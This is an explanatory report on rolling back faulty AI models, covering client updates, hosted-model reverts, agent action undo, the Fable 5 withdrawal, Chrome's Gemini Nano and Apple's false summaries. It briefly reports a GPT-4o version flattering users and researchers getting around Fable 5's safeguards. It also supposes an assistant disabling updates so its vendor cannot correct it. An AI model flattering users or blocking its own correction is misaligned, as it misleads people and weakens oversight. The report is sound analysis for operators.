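Anyone who installed Claude Code through a package manager, a tool that installs and updates software from a catalogue, has to update by hand unless they have set up automatic updates. An organisation can switch updates off or forbid versions above a certain number. Users can also choose a "stable" channel that runs about a week behind and skips releases with serious faults. The delay may have spared some users the word limit, which lasted four days, but it would have kept others on medium effort for about another week.

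Some installations also block any version below a minimum set by the user or employer. This was not a problem in April, because Anthropic restored the old behaviour in new releases with higher numbers instead of returning machines to an old release. Users can still install an earlier release by its number, but that does not guarantee an earlier model. NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.68*, which reproduces the notes for the release that introduced medium effort, records that Anthropic also removed Opus 4 and 4.1 from Claude Code on its own API and moved anyone who had chosen them to Opus 4.6.

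InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) mentions one report of the fault outlasting the fix, from a Reddit user who found instructions to be brief in the system prompt after Anthropic had announced their removal. The evidence is thin, because the wording the user quotes, "short and concise", differs from the limits of 25 and 100 words and may belong to a separate instruction that Anthropic never meant to remove. Or the user may have been running an old copy of the client.

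An incident in January 2026 followed the same pattern in less than an hour. Version 2.1.27 of Claude Code had a memory leak, so it used more and more of the computer's memory. According to Anthropic's *Some users are experiencing memory leaks in Claude Code 2.1.27* (2026), the company had identified the problem by 20:18 UTC on 31 January and had a fix by 20:41. At 21:06 it declared the incident resolved and told users to update to version 2.1.29. Like CrowdStrike's 78 minutes, these times show how fast the vendor published a fix, not how fast users' machines received it. The repair was far easier than CrowdStrike's because the affected computers still worked.

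Other software between the user and a hosted model can also need a fix that each customer must install. Some companies use LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests from their own programs to model providers. Two versions of it broke the reuse of saved processing for Claude Code sessions that went through Amazon's cloud between 4 and 10 July 2026. The answers were still correct, but LiteLLM reports that affected customers' daily spending doubled or tripled. Customers had to install the fix that LiteLLM released on 10 July, and neither Anthropic nor Amazon could have ended the problem by reverting a model.

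### The rollback that had to be repeated

A rollback may fix a problem only temporarily, even when everything is on the provider's own servers. At about 1:59 a.m. Pacific time on 25 July 2026, a new configuration at OpenAI stopped an internal service from fetching user data, and some people could not log in to ChatGPT or hold conversations. Engineers rolled the configuration back and restored service by about 2:50, but the errors returned at 4:24.

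OpenAI (2026) traces the second outage to a bug in its deployment system. The bug had stopped the block on the faulty configuration from working, so an automated deployment installed that configuration again. Engineers repeated the rollback, applied the block correctly, and had everything running by 4:58. A provider that restores old weights faces the same risk if its deployment system still lists the faulty version as the one to install.

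### Times compared

Times in the table start from the first release of each faulty change. The client fixes have no completion time, because each machine was fixed when its user installed the new version and restarted the program.

| Case | What the provider reverted or fixed | From release to start of revert or fix | From start to completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Weights | 4 days | About 24 hours |
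| Claude, requests sent to wrong servers, 2025 | Serving software (routing) | 30 days | 12 days on Anthropic's platform and Google's cloud, 14 on Amazon's |
| Claude, stray characters, 2025 | Serving software (settings) | Just over 2 days for Opus 4.1 | 5 more days for Sonnet 4 |
| Claude, likeliest word dropped, 2025 | Serving software (word selection) | About 10 days for Haiku 3.5 | 8 more days for Opus 3 |
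| Claude Code, reasoning effort, 2026 | Default setting | 34 days | Apparently 15 more days for Pro and Max, then as clients updated |
| Claude Code, lost reasoning, 2026 | Client program | 15 days | As clients updated |
| Claude Code, word limits, 2026 | System prompt, shipped with the client | 4 days | As clients updated |
| ChatGPT web outage, 14 July 2026 | Traffic routing | 39 minutes | About 1 minute |
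| OpenAI outage, 25 July 2026 | Server configuration | Under 51 minutes | About 3 hours after release, including the second outage |

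## What can central rollback not undo, and what does central control cost?

A rollback changes a model's future answers but can't undo what people have already done because of earlier ones. OpenAI acknowledged that the faulty GPT-4o update of April 2025 flattered users and could also fuel anger and reinforce negative emotions. It also said it had come to recognise that people use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. Someone may, for example, have quit a job before the rollback because the model encouraged them. Such cases would be very hard to count because OpenAI can see conversations but not what users do afterwards.

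A rollback also doesn't fix work that people have already saved. Programmers who used Claude Code during its bad weeks in spring 2026 kept the code it had written. Most of them use version control, which records every change to a program, so they can find the lines from those weeks, but they still have to work out which ones are wrong. Someone who pasted a chatbot's paragraph into a contract probably has no such record.

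Many assistants also keep notes about their users between conversations, and rolling back the weights does not delete these notes. If the faulty GPT-4o had saved a note that a user's business plan was brilliant, the restored model would have received that note with the user's next question. OpenAI found that stored memory made the flattery worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

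Researchers have paid little attention to repairing this kind of memory. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) classified 435 works on AI agents that carry information from one task to the next. Of these, 269 dealt with retrieving stored information and only 27 offered any way to roll it back. The survey covers a selection of research, so these figures don't show how many commercial products have an undo function.

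Deleting a bad note may not be enough, because the agent may have copied it into a summary, or a search tool may hold it as an embedding, a list of numbers used to find related text. Ding and colleagues argue that a deletion has to reach all of these copies. They also warn that an old summary can override newer evidence if the search ranks it higher.

If an operator instead restores a snapshot of the memory, the agent loses everything it stored after that snapshot, good and bad, so a snapshot from just before the fault is much more useful than one from a week earlier.

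*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* describes an alternative called the *reversible migration*, a change to the data's layout that comes with a tested way to reverse it. For example, an update might split each customer's name into two fields. If the engineers also wrote a script that rejoins the fields, they can return to the old layout without losing entries made since the update. No script can do this if the update discarded information, for example by replacing dates of birth with ages.

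### Undoing an agent's actions in other systems

An agent can also change things outside its own memory, and some of those changes are easier to undo than others. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts an agent's actions into four classes.

| Class of action | Example | What it takes to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only (the paper's term is "idempotent") | Searching a database | Nothing |
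| Reversible | Creating a file | An exact inverse, such as deleting the file |
| Compensable | Sending an email or booking a ticket | A second action that offsets the first, such as a correction or a cancellation with a fee |
| Irreversible | Settling a payment, or deleting the only copy of some data | No remedy exists, or it costs too much |

The paper calls an action *a* reversible if an inverse action, *a*⁻¹, returns the world exactly to its earlier state. A compensable action has only a compensating action, comp(*a*), which leaves the world in a different but acceptable state.

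Some actions can't be undone because they involve other people. The recipient of an email may already have read it and acted on it. A settled payment belongs to somebody else, who may refuse to return it. In other cases the information needed for the repair no longer exists, as when an agent deletes data that nobody had backed up. A backup would have made that deletion reversible, so whether an action can be undone depends partly on what people prepared beforehand. Zhai and colleagues point out that a more capable model can't make an action easier to undo once the agent has taken it, but that better tools can. For example, if an email tool waits ten minutes before sending a message, staff can cancel the message during that time with no after-effects.

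Programmers faced the same problem long before language models. In 1987 the computer scientists Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the *saga*, which breaks a long job into small transactions and gives each one a compensating transaction to undo it. If a travel agent's program books a flight and a hotel and then fails to book a car, it cancels the hotel first and then the flight, because later steps may depend on earlier ones.

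*POLAR* (2026) describes two systems that apply this idea to AI agents. SagaLLM (2025) prepares the compensating actions when it plans a job and runs them in reverse order if the job fails. STRATUS (2026) keeps a running list of completed actions so that a separate "undo agent" can reverse them.

SagaLLM relies on a language model for parts of the recovery, including finding the details that each compensating action needs. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) criticises this because the model may make mistakes, such as inventing a booking number. The objection is stronger after a faulty update, because the model working out the corrections could be the one the provider has just withdrawn. Ordinary program code or a different model should work them out instead.

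Recovery gets harder when several agents work on the same systems. If one agent reserves stock and a second agent sells it, cancelling the reservation affects the sale. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) notes that the operator may then have to coordinate the repair across agents, and would require explicit authorisation for any action that the operator can't offset. *Task-State Governance* (2026) adds that an undo button should show users which effects will remain, so that they don't assume everything has gone back to normal.

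### A worked example

Suppose a wholesaler uses an agent to write to returning customers. At 9:00 the provider releases a faulty update to the model behind the agent, and at 15:00 it rolls the update back. In those six hours the agent reads 400 customer records and emails 60 customers an offer of 40% off instead of the usual 4%. It also enters the 40% discount in the database for each of the 60 and saves a note in its memory that returning customers get 40% off.

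After the rollback, the wholesaler still has to do the following:

1. **Pause the agent.** The restored model would read the note and might go on offering 40%.
2. **Repair the memory.** Staff delete the note and any summary that repeats it. If they can't find every copy, they restore the snapshot from 8:55 and lose whatever useful notes the agent has made since, such as a customer's new delivery instructions.
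3. **Repair the database.** The agent's log contains the old discounts, so a script can put them back for 55 of the 60 customers. A salesperson has since agreed other terms with the remaining five, and the script has to leave those entries for a person to check. Restoring the whole database from a snapshot would be quicker, but it would erase every order the firm has taken since.
4. **Deal with the emails.** Staff can send a correction, but nine customers have already ordered. If each order has a list price of £500, honouring the offer costs the firm £180 more per order than the usual discount, or £1,620 in all. Refusing to honour it would save the money but annoy the customers, and it might break a contract.

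The 400 records that the agent only read need no repair.

The example also shows a weakness in Zhai and colleagues' *reversibility ratio*, the share of an agent's tools that are either read-only or exactly reversible. The wholesaler's agent has four tools: reading records, editing them, writing notes and sending email. All but email qualify, so the ratio is 0.75. Zhai and colleagues infer that, on average, at least a quarter of the agent's actions will be hard to undo. That would be about 130 of the 521 actions here, but only 60 were emails. The inference works only if the agent uses each tool about equally often. The wholesaler could judge the risk better by estimating how many emails its agent can send before somebody notices a fault.

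All these repairs depend on good records. Ding and colleagues want each action linked to the stored information that led to it. The wholesaler could then look up every offer based on the 40% note, including any the agent made after the rollback.

The wholesaler could also have limited the damage beforehand. For agents that change records or trigger other processes, *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* suggests trying an update in shadow mode, where the new version takes no live actions, or having a person approve each action. These precautions make sense, but the paper tests only its statistical method, and only in simulation, so it doesn't show how well they work with a real agent.

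### When the earlier version is gone

A rollback also needs an earlier version to return to, and providers regularly retire old models. Keeping an old model available uses chips that could run a newer one. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* reports that Anthropic announced the retirement of three Claude 3 models in May 2025 and shut off access two months later. About 200 people attended a mock funeral for Claude 3 in San Francisco that August.

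OpenAI gave its users no such notice. When it launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT a few days after the funeral, it removed GPT-4o and other models. Some users complained that the removal had broken their workflows, and others missed GPT-4o's personality. Three days after the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would bring GPT-4o back. He later said that suddenly withdrawing models that users depended on in their work had been a mistake.

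OpenAI could reverse its decision quickly because it evidently still had the weights and enough capacity to run them. A customer who depends on a hosted model can't count on the provider keeping either. Platformer argues that AI companies should give users several months' notice before they withdraw a model, unless there is a risk of catastrophic harm.

The episode also raises the question of who decides whether a version is good, because some customers may regard a provider's correction as a fault. OpenAI had rolled back one version of GPT-4o because it flattered users too much, and it said GPT-5 was less prone to flattery. Yet many users wanted GPT-4o back, partly because they found it warm.

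Even if the old model is still available, going back to it can break things, because customers adapt their own software to the new one. Suppose an insurer's program needs the model to return each claim in a fixed format. The old model needed a page of instructions and examples to do this reliably, but the new one needs only two sentences, so the insurer deletes the rest. If the provider then goes back to the old model, the answers may arrive in the wrong format and the program may reject them. The insurer can avoid this by saving each prompt with the name of the model it was written for and restoring both together. But if the provider switches models without warning, the insurer may learn of the change only when the program starts rejecting answers.

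### The withdrawal of June 2026

Central control lets a provider send every user a faulty update as well as a fix. The flattering version of GPT-4o reached all ChatGPT users within about two days. Someone running a downloaded model would have kept the old version until they chose to replace it. Central control also makes it possible to remove a model altogether, and someone other than the provider may make that decision.

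Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share an underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received a US government order to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. That day, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that the company was disabling both models for all customers. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they logged in, so it cut off Americans too. Its other models stayed available.

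Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify software weaknesses. Anthropic argued that this didn't justify a recall, because several less capable models could find the same weaknesses. On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own products the next day, 19 days after the order. Customers who used it through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's clouds waited longer.

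Anthropic restored Fable 5 with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests for signs of misuse. The classifier blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also stopped harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. Fable 5 passed blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and notified the user. Programmers who had used Fable 5 before 12 June might therefore have found it less useful when it returned, even if its weights had not changed.

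The withdrawal caused an outage that customers could not repair themselves. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that businesses which had built the models into their work had to stop mid-task. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to search their internal tools, sales platforms and code-management systems for connections to the two models, and to consider disabling or rerouting those connections. *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the British MP Al Carns said hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had suddenly lost access to Fable 5.

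Carns's statement doesn't establish that patients were affected. Fable 5 had been out for only three days, so few hospitals could have depended on it yet. Most businesses probably still had prompts that worked with an older Claude model. The same order a year after release could have done much more harm, because by then many customers would have rewritten their software for Fable 5 and Anthropic might have retired some older models.

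Woodward and Rogoyski, of the University of Surrey, observe that companies' continuity plans had not covered this risk. Such plans typically deal with a supplier that fails and then tries to restore its service. Here the supplier's systems worked, but the law barred it from running the models for many of its customers. Woodward and Rogoyski add that customers usually had no remedy under their contracts.

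The next order of this kind is also hard to plan for. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes the US government's arrangements since June as a de facto licensing system for AI models. In October the government still had not published the framework behind it, so it was unclear which models it covered.

### Who should be able to switch a model off?

O'Brien and colleagues argue for central control in *Deployment Corrections* (2023). Tests before release can miss dangerous abilities or uses, so they say a developer needs to be able to restrict or withdraw a model later. The developer loses that ability once it publishes the model's weights, as Khawam points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026).

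The June withdrawal gives this argument some support. Whether or not the government's order was justified, someone had found a gap in Fable 5's safeguards, and Anthropic could ensure that every returning user got the stronger version. The developer of a downloaded model could not have done that.

In July 2026, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI announced that it would release the weights of its model Kimi K3. Woodward and Rogoyski summarise tests in which British and American government institutes had the model attack a simulated company network. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards didn't stop it from trying. The strongest American models, run with some safeguards switched off, succeeded six or seven times in ten. Those models are more dangerous without safeguards, but their providers can still add protections or withdraw the models.

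Critics of central control reply that the provider may misjudge the effects of a withdrawal. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026) accepts that the provider knows its model best, but warns of "authority without consequence". A provider can judge how dangerous a model is in general. It knows much less about what happens at a particular hospital when a tool disappears mid-shift, and the hospital has to deal with the results.

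Central control also raises the problem of who controls the provider. Anthropic believes governments should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent legal process, but it objected to the June order because it considered the process neither fair nor transparent. Many European politicians went further. Nolan reports that the former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and said others can unplug any infrastructure they control. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) called the order a significant step towards making such cut-offs normal.

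Woodward and Rogoyski compare this dependence to satellite navigation. The United States deliberately made civilian GPS signals less accurate until 2000, and could still deny the service in a crisis after that. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with the United States. They conclude that most countries can't afford to train models at the pace of the leading companies. A more realistic goal is to run models on computers within their own borders, including open-weight models that no foreign provider can switch off.

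An organisation that runs its own copy has to find faults itself, or wait for the developer to announce them, and then install the correction. It may also have to accept a weaker model, though that matters less for simple jobs such as sorting emails. Sandra Wachter of the University of Oxford told Nolan that if the gap is only a few percentage points, closing it may not be worth the expense. The supply of new versions is also insecure, because China could forbid its companies to release future models. Existing copies would then keep working but might get no further corrections from their developers.

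Few organisations have to choose one approach for everything. A European executive told Fortune (2026) that the pressing question for most businesses is "how to reduce critical dependencies while alternatives mature". A hospital could use a hosted model to draft letters, where a three-week interruption would only be a nuisance, and run a smaller model on its own servers for work that can't stop. The hospital's IT staff would then control the rollback of that model, but they would have to test the earlier version regularly with the hospital's real prompts, because it may no longer work with software that has since been updated.

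## Can a faulty model on phones and PCs be called back?

An *on-device model* runs on the user's own phone or computer. If it is faulty, the vendor can usually replace or remove it over the internet, so technicians don't have to visit each machine as they did after the CrowdStrike crashes. But devices receive the correction at different times, and some may never install it.

The Chrome browser, for example, downloads Gemini Nano, a small language model from Google, to desktop computers and uses it to detect scams. Websites can also use the model for jobs such as summarising a page. Google engineers Chen and Iyengar (2025), in *On-device GenAI in Chrome, Chromebook Plus, and Pixel Watch with LiteRT-LM*, write that the software that runs such models in these products reaches hundreds of millions of devices.

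### How Chrome installs and updates the model

The first download normally starts when a website calls a feature that needs the model. According to Google's *Understand built-in model management in Chrome* (2025), Chrome tests the computer's graphics chip and picks a larger or smaller version of Gemini Nano. Some computers with weak graphics chips can run the model on the main processor instead, and the rest don't get it. Android Authority's *Google reveals how much free space Chrome wants to install local AI* (2026) reports that the model takes up about 4 GB, but that Chrome won't download it without about 20 GB of free space and an unmetered internet connection (one the computer doesn't treat as having a data limit).

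After that, Chrome checks for a new version of the model when the browser starts. It downloads the whole model again, because working out the differences between two such large files can be slow, and it keeps using the old version until the download is complete. Chrome then switches versions without restarting. The next request goes to the new model, though an answer in progress during the switch may fail.

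Chrome also checks every day for new *adapters*, small sets of extra weights that specialise the model for one feature, such as proofreading. Google can therefore correct a faulty adapter sooner than a faulty base model, and with a much smaller download. A fault in the base model is also more serious because, as Chen and Iyengar explain, several features share it. The features share one model because storing a separate multi-billion-parameter model for each would take too much room.

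Chrome delivers the model through its component updater, which updates parts of the browser separately from the browser as a whole. The updater runs inside the browser, according to *Component Updater*, a guide from Chromium, the open-source project on which Google builds Chrome. It starts checking for updates six minutes after the browser starts and leaves long pauses between updates.

### How a withdrawal would reach each computer

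Suppose Google releases a new version of Gemini Nano and finds the next morning that it gets people's names wrong in summaries. Google would first stop offering that version, which protects computers that haven't downloaded it yet. To fix the others, it would have to publish a replacement, either the previous weights or a corrected model.

On a home PC, Chrome starts its update check six minutes after the user opens it, and a 4 GB download takes about 11 minutes at 50 megabits per second. The faulty model stays in use until the replacement is installed. If 100 office PCs sharing a 500-megabit-per-second connection all downloaded the model at once, they would need at least an hour and three-quarters. Many computers would wait much longer.

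| State of the computer | What happens to the faulty model |
|---|---|
| Off, or Chrome closed | It stays on the disk. When someone opens Chrome, it can answer requests until the replacement arrives. |
| Chrome left open for days | It may stay in use until the next restart, because Google describes a check for new base models only at start-up. |
| On a metered connection, such as a phone's hotspot | It stays in use until the computer joins an unmetered network. |
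| Component updates switched off | It presumably stays in use until an administrator removes it or allows updates again. |
| On-device AI switched off | Chrome has already deleted it. |

Keeping the browser closed delays updates to the model more than updates to Chrome itself. Google's *Updates technical document* (2021), a guide for administrators, says that a separate program can install a new version of Chrome while the browser is closed, as long as the computer is on and connected. The component updater, which delivers the model, can't do this because it runs inside the browser.

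Chrome deliberately does not attempt model updates over metered connections, a change recorded in Chromium's *Disable model updates over metered connetions*. This makes sense for routine releases, since a 4 GB download could use up a monthly data allowance, but it also delays urgent corrections.

Some organisations have turned off component updates. STIG Viewer's *Google Chrome Current Windows Security Technical Implementation Guide* (2025), a copy of a US military security checklist, notes that this also blocks the model's download. The checklist instead tells administrators to forbid the model through a dedicated policy. This policy is safer in a recall because it also deletes any copy Chrome has already downloaded.

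Finding out who still has the faulty version would be difficult. Google deliberately hides the model's version number from websites. A user can look it up on one of Chrome's internal pages, and administrators have a report that lists the browser version on each managed machine. But two computers with the same browser version can have different models, because Chrome updates the model separately from the browser.

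### Going back to an older model, or removing it

Chrome users can't return to an older version of the browser's built-in AI model. When Ellis (2025) asked on a Google discussion forum, in *Chrome Built-in-AI version control*, whether people could install an older version by hand, Thomas Steiner, who works with developers at Google, replied that there was no way to continue using an old one. Administrators can return the browser to one of its last three versions, according to Google's 2021 guide, but that procedure covers only the browser.

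Google could probably send out an older model. Chromium's installer code for Chrome 105 (2022) rejected any component with a lower version number than the one already on the computer. The code for Chrome 141 (2025) no longer has this check, and a comment in it mentions support for "component downgrades". Even if another part of the update system still rejects lower numbers, Google could give the old weights a new, higher number. Google's page on model management describes updates and deletions but no rollback.

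Either way, the computer would have to download the old model again. When Chrome starts, the installer picks one downloaded version of each component and deletes the others, so the old model is no longer on the disk.

Removing the model is much quicker than replacing it. Chrome deletes it when disk space runs low, when an organisation's policy forbids it, or when the computer has gone 30 days without meeting the model's requirements. Chrome can do this even while a website is using the model. The Edge browser has a similar policy, and Microsoft's *Settings for GenAI local foundational model* says that a change takes effect without a browser restart. An IT department could therefore remove a faulty model from all its connected PCs without waiting for the vendor to fix it.

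Home users depend on a setting that Google began to introduce in February 2026. When a user turns off on-device AI, Chrome removes the model and stops downloading or updating it, according to a Google statement in Android Authority's *Google weighs in on Chrome's weights.bin controversy* (2026). But Android Authority's *How to remove Gemini Nano from Chrome* (2026) reports that the setting was still missing for many people in May. They had to disable two experimental settings, restart Chrome and then delete the model's folder by hand. If they deleted only the folder, Chrome could download the model again.

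Google can also turn off some browser features remotely, through a settings file that Chrome fetches every 30 minutes and applies after a restart. Google could probably stop a faulty Gemini Nano model this way. Google's *Understand Chrome Variations* doesn't mention Gemini Nano, but it says that most features controlled this way also appear among Chrome's experimental settings, and Gemini Nano appears there.

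Deleting the model should not break Chrome, because Chromium's developers require the browser to work when a component is missing. But the user loses any scam protection that depends on the model, and websites lose features such as summaries. A slightly inaccurate model may be better than none until a corrected one is ready.

Restoring a deleted model can also take some work. In May 2026 Gemini Nano disappeared from the computer of a developer, Li, who eventually found that the on-device AI setting was off but could not remember changing it (Li, 2026, *The LLM has suddenly become unavailable*). Steiner suggested that Google might have introduced the setting switched off by mistake. Li switched it on and ran two commands to start the download. Chrome downloads a deleted model again only when a website or other program requests one, so if Google deleted a model everywhere and then released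 a good version, some computers would be without it for a long time.

### What Chrome can detect by itself

Chrome has two automatic checks that could limit the harm from a bad model. The first tests the model after the download. Chromium's configuration code lets Google send a list of prompts with the model, each with some text that the answer should contain. If the model can't name the capital of France, for example, something is badly wrong with it or with the computer. A test like this could catch a damaged file, but it would probably miss a model that writes fluent summaries with the wrong names.

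The second check counts crashes. In August 2025, Chieng reported in *Summarizer API* (2025) that Chrome's summarising feature had stopped working that week. Chrome's internal page showed that the model had crashed three times, the maximum, so Chrome refused to run it. Another developer had the same problem. Chrome did not go back to an earlier model, so the feature was unavailable.

Eight days after the first report, Chieng wrote that a newer version of Chrome seemed to have fixed the problem. This suggests that the fault lay at least partly in the browser and not in the weights, although the cause remains unclear from the discussion. The repair needed no special procedure, since a browser with a broken summariser can still install its own updates. But Google's guide for administrators warns that a new version of Chrome may take a week or more to reach all of an organisation's machines, because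 Google releases it in stages.

### iPhones, Android phones and Windows PCs

Apple changes its on-device language model through operating system updates. iPhone owners can switch off Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features, but can't choose an earlier version of the language model. They can return to an earlier version of the whole system only while Apple still authorises it, usually for a short time after the next version comes out.

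On Android, a system service called AICore downloads Gemini Nano and shares it between apps. Google can update the model separately from Android, so it can correct a fault without waiting for each phone maker to prepare an operating system update. Apps use the version that AICore has installed. If a new version breaks a note-taking app's summaries, the app's developer can rewrite the prompt, switch the feature off or send the text to a hosted model, but can't restore the old version on people's phones.

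Microsoft uses Windows Update to deliver the models built into its Copilot+ PCs, which have a special chip for AI. The models come in separate packages from the monthly system update, but a PC whose owner has paused updates would still have to wait for a corrected model. Microsoft's policy for Edge governs only the model that the browser downloads, so an administrator could not use it to delete a faulty model that belongs to Windows.

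Google can replace a faulty model on Android or in Chrome without changing the rest of the system, which makes the correction smaller and easier to test. Apple has to prepare and test a system update, but it knows which model goes with which version of iOS, so it can more easily work out which phones have a fault.

### Apple's false headlines

Apple had to withdraw an on-device feature in January 2025. Apple Intelligence could summarize a phone's notifications, and some of its summaries of news alerts were false. Willison (2024) understood that a three-billion-parameter Apple model wrote the summaries on the phone.

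In December 2024, the week Apple Intelligence became available in the United Kingdom, the BBC complained that a summary of one of its alerts falsely said Luigi Mangione, accused of murdering the chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, had shot himself. Probably in November, when the International Criminal Court issued an arrest warrant for the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, another summary of a New York Times headline about the warrant said he had been arrested. Advanced Television's *Apple suspends AI news after BBC complaints* (2025) lists two more false summaries, one announcing Luke Littler as world darts champion before the final was played and the other saying that the tennis player Rafael Nadal had come out as gay.

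At first Apple planned to keep the feature and label the summaries more clearly, which would not have made them more accurate. iDownloadBlog's *Apple has temporarily disabled notification summaries for news and entertainment* quotes a statement from early January in which Apple promised an update "in the coming weeks" that would make clear when a text was a summary.

Apple changed course on 16 January, when it released a test version of iOS 18.3, its next iPhone system, that disabled the summaries for news and entertainment apps. Straight Arrow News' *Apple pulling new AI news summary feature after series of false headlines* reports both the release and Apple's announcement that the change would reach all users later. Engadget's *Apple pauses AI notification summaries of news alerts in latest iOS beta* reports the same change in the test versions for iPads and Macs. Apple released iOS 18.3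 to the public on 27 January, more than six weeks after the BBC's complaint.

Each phone therefore had to download and install a system update, although Apple did not need to change the model's weights. The update only had to stop the phone from summarising certain apps' notifications. iDrop News' *Apple Shuts Down AI News Summaries in Third iOS 18.3 Beta* notes that the ban on summaries covered every app in the news and entertainment category, including Disney+ and even GarageBand, Apple's music-making app. These apps' ordinary notifications still appeared.

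The case was easy to fix because the phone still received the BBC's original headline and could show it unchanged once the summary was gone. Nobody had to find or test an earlier model. Apple switched off one use of the model and kept the model itself for other work, although Engadget calls the change a "rare rollback".

The BBC could only complain, because its app sent a correct headline and the phone rewrote it afterwards. Users could turn off the summaries in their settings, but first they had to know that the summaries were unreliable. Anyone who neither turned them off nor installed the update could go on receiving false headlines under the BBC's logo.

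Apple spent most of the six weeks on the decision. About five weeks passed between the BBC's complaint and the test version, and 11 days between the test version and the public release. A hosted feature would have saved Apple most of those 11 days and the further wait while users installed the update, but it would not have made Apple decide sooner. BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* reports that Apple was under growing pressure to withdraw the feature and that Reporters Without Borders, which campaigns for press freedom, blamed the errors on rushing out new features.

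### Faults that could block their own repair

A phone can still install an update when its model writes false headlines. Chrome could also still download a new version after the Gemini Nano crashes that Chieng reported, because it runs the model in a separate process from the rest of the browser. CrowdStrike's faulty file, by contrast, crashed the whole computer.

A few uses of on-device models could come closer to that situation, most obviously security software. Suppose an antivirus program uses a model to choose which files to quarantine, and a new version of the model misclassifies a Windows system file as malware. The program removes the file, and the computer no longer starts. A McAfee antivirus update caused similar damage in April 2010, with no language model involved. It misidentified a necessary Windows XP file as a virus, and many computers restarted repeatedly or lost their network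 connection. Somebody then had to repair them on site.

An assistant with permission to change the computer's settings could also prevent the vendor from correcting it remotely. For example, a user might ask it to make a slow laptop faster, and it might switch off automatic updates or remove the driver for the Wi-Fi card. The laptop would still start, and a person who knew what had happened could reverse the change in a few minutes, but the vendor could not do so remotely. Even if the model were replaced, someone would still have to find the altered setting and reverse it.

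Hardware drivers are a third risk. A model usually runs on the graphics chip or a special AI chip, and the driver for that chip works partly in the kernel, as CrowdStrike's sensor does. A new version of a model might use the chip in a way that triggers an old driver bug and crashes the computer. If the model runs only when the user asks for a summary, the user can restart the computer and avoid using the summariser until a fix arrives. If the model starts automatically, the computer may crash again before it can download the fix.

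Chrome waits six minutes after it opens before checking for a new model. If a web page started the faulty model as soon as the browser opened and the computer crashed within those six minutes, Chrome would never reach that check. The user could still stop the crashes by keeping the browser closed. The separate program that updates Chrome could then install a corrected version in the background, if Google had put the fix in the browser and not only in the model.

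## What happens to fine-tuned and downloaded copies when the original is faulty?

Chrome regularly checks for a new version of Gemini Nano, so Google can replace a faulty one without knowing whose computers it is on. Many companies instead copy someone else's model and train it further for their own use. If the original turns out to be faulty, its developer may correct it within days, but the companies' copies don't change until somebody rebuilds them.

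The original is the *base model*, a general-purpose model. A *fine-tuned model* is a version of it that someone has trained further for a particular use. An insurer might train a base model on 5,000 past claims so that it sorts new claims as the firm's staff would.

### How a fine-tuned model inherits a fault

Fine-tuning begins with the base model's weights. The training program gives the model an example, measures the error in its answer and changes the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this thousands of times. If a fault in the base model never causes an error on the insurer's 5,000 claims, the program makes no changes to correct it. Suppose the base model treats 29 February as an impossible date, and no claim in the training set has that date. The insurer's model will almost certainly have the same fault, and the firm may not find out until the next leap year.

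*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in the first and longest stage of training, and that this knowledge is hard to remove afterwards. Fine-tuning on a few thousand claims is therefore unlikely to correct an error about medicine or tax law that the base model learned from a vast body of text.

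Fine-tuning can also change a model in ways nobody intended. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, describe research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safeguards through small, seemingly harmless changes, which standard tests often failed to detect. A customer therefore can't assume that its fine-tuned model has exactly the same faults as the base. When the developer announces a fault, the customer has reason to test its own model for it but can't be sure the fault is there.

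Rolling back the fine-tuned model often doesn't help. If the insurer trained versions in March and June from the same base, the March version can't handle leap days either. The insurer would have to go back to a model built on an older base, if it ever had one.

However, a fine-tuned model can avoid a fault that the developer introduces later. If the developer releases a faulty version of the base model in July, the insurer's June model keeps working because it contains the old weights.

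### Why an adapter fits only one base model

Full fine-tuning changes all the weights and saves a complete new model. Another method, which takes less computing power, leaves the base model unchanged and trains an adapter, such as the one Chrome uses for proofreading. Most adapters use low-rank adaptation (LoRA).

A language model does much of its work by multiplying by large tables of numbers, or matrices. If *W* is one of the base model's matrices, LoRA trains two much thinner matrices, *B* and *A*, and the model then uses

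*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

If *W* is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a typical setting, *B* is 4,096 by 16 and *A* is 16 by 4,096, so together they contain 131,072 numbers, less than 1% as many.

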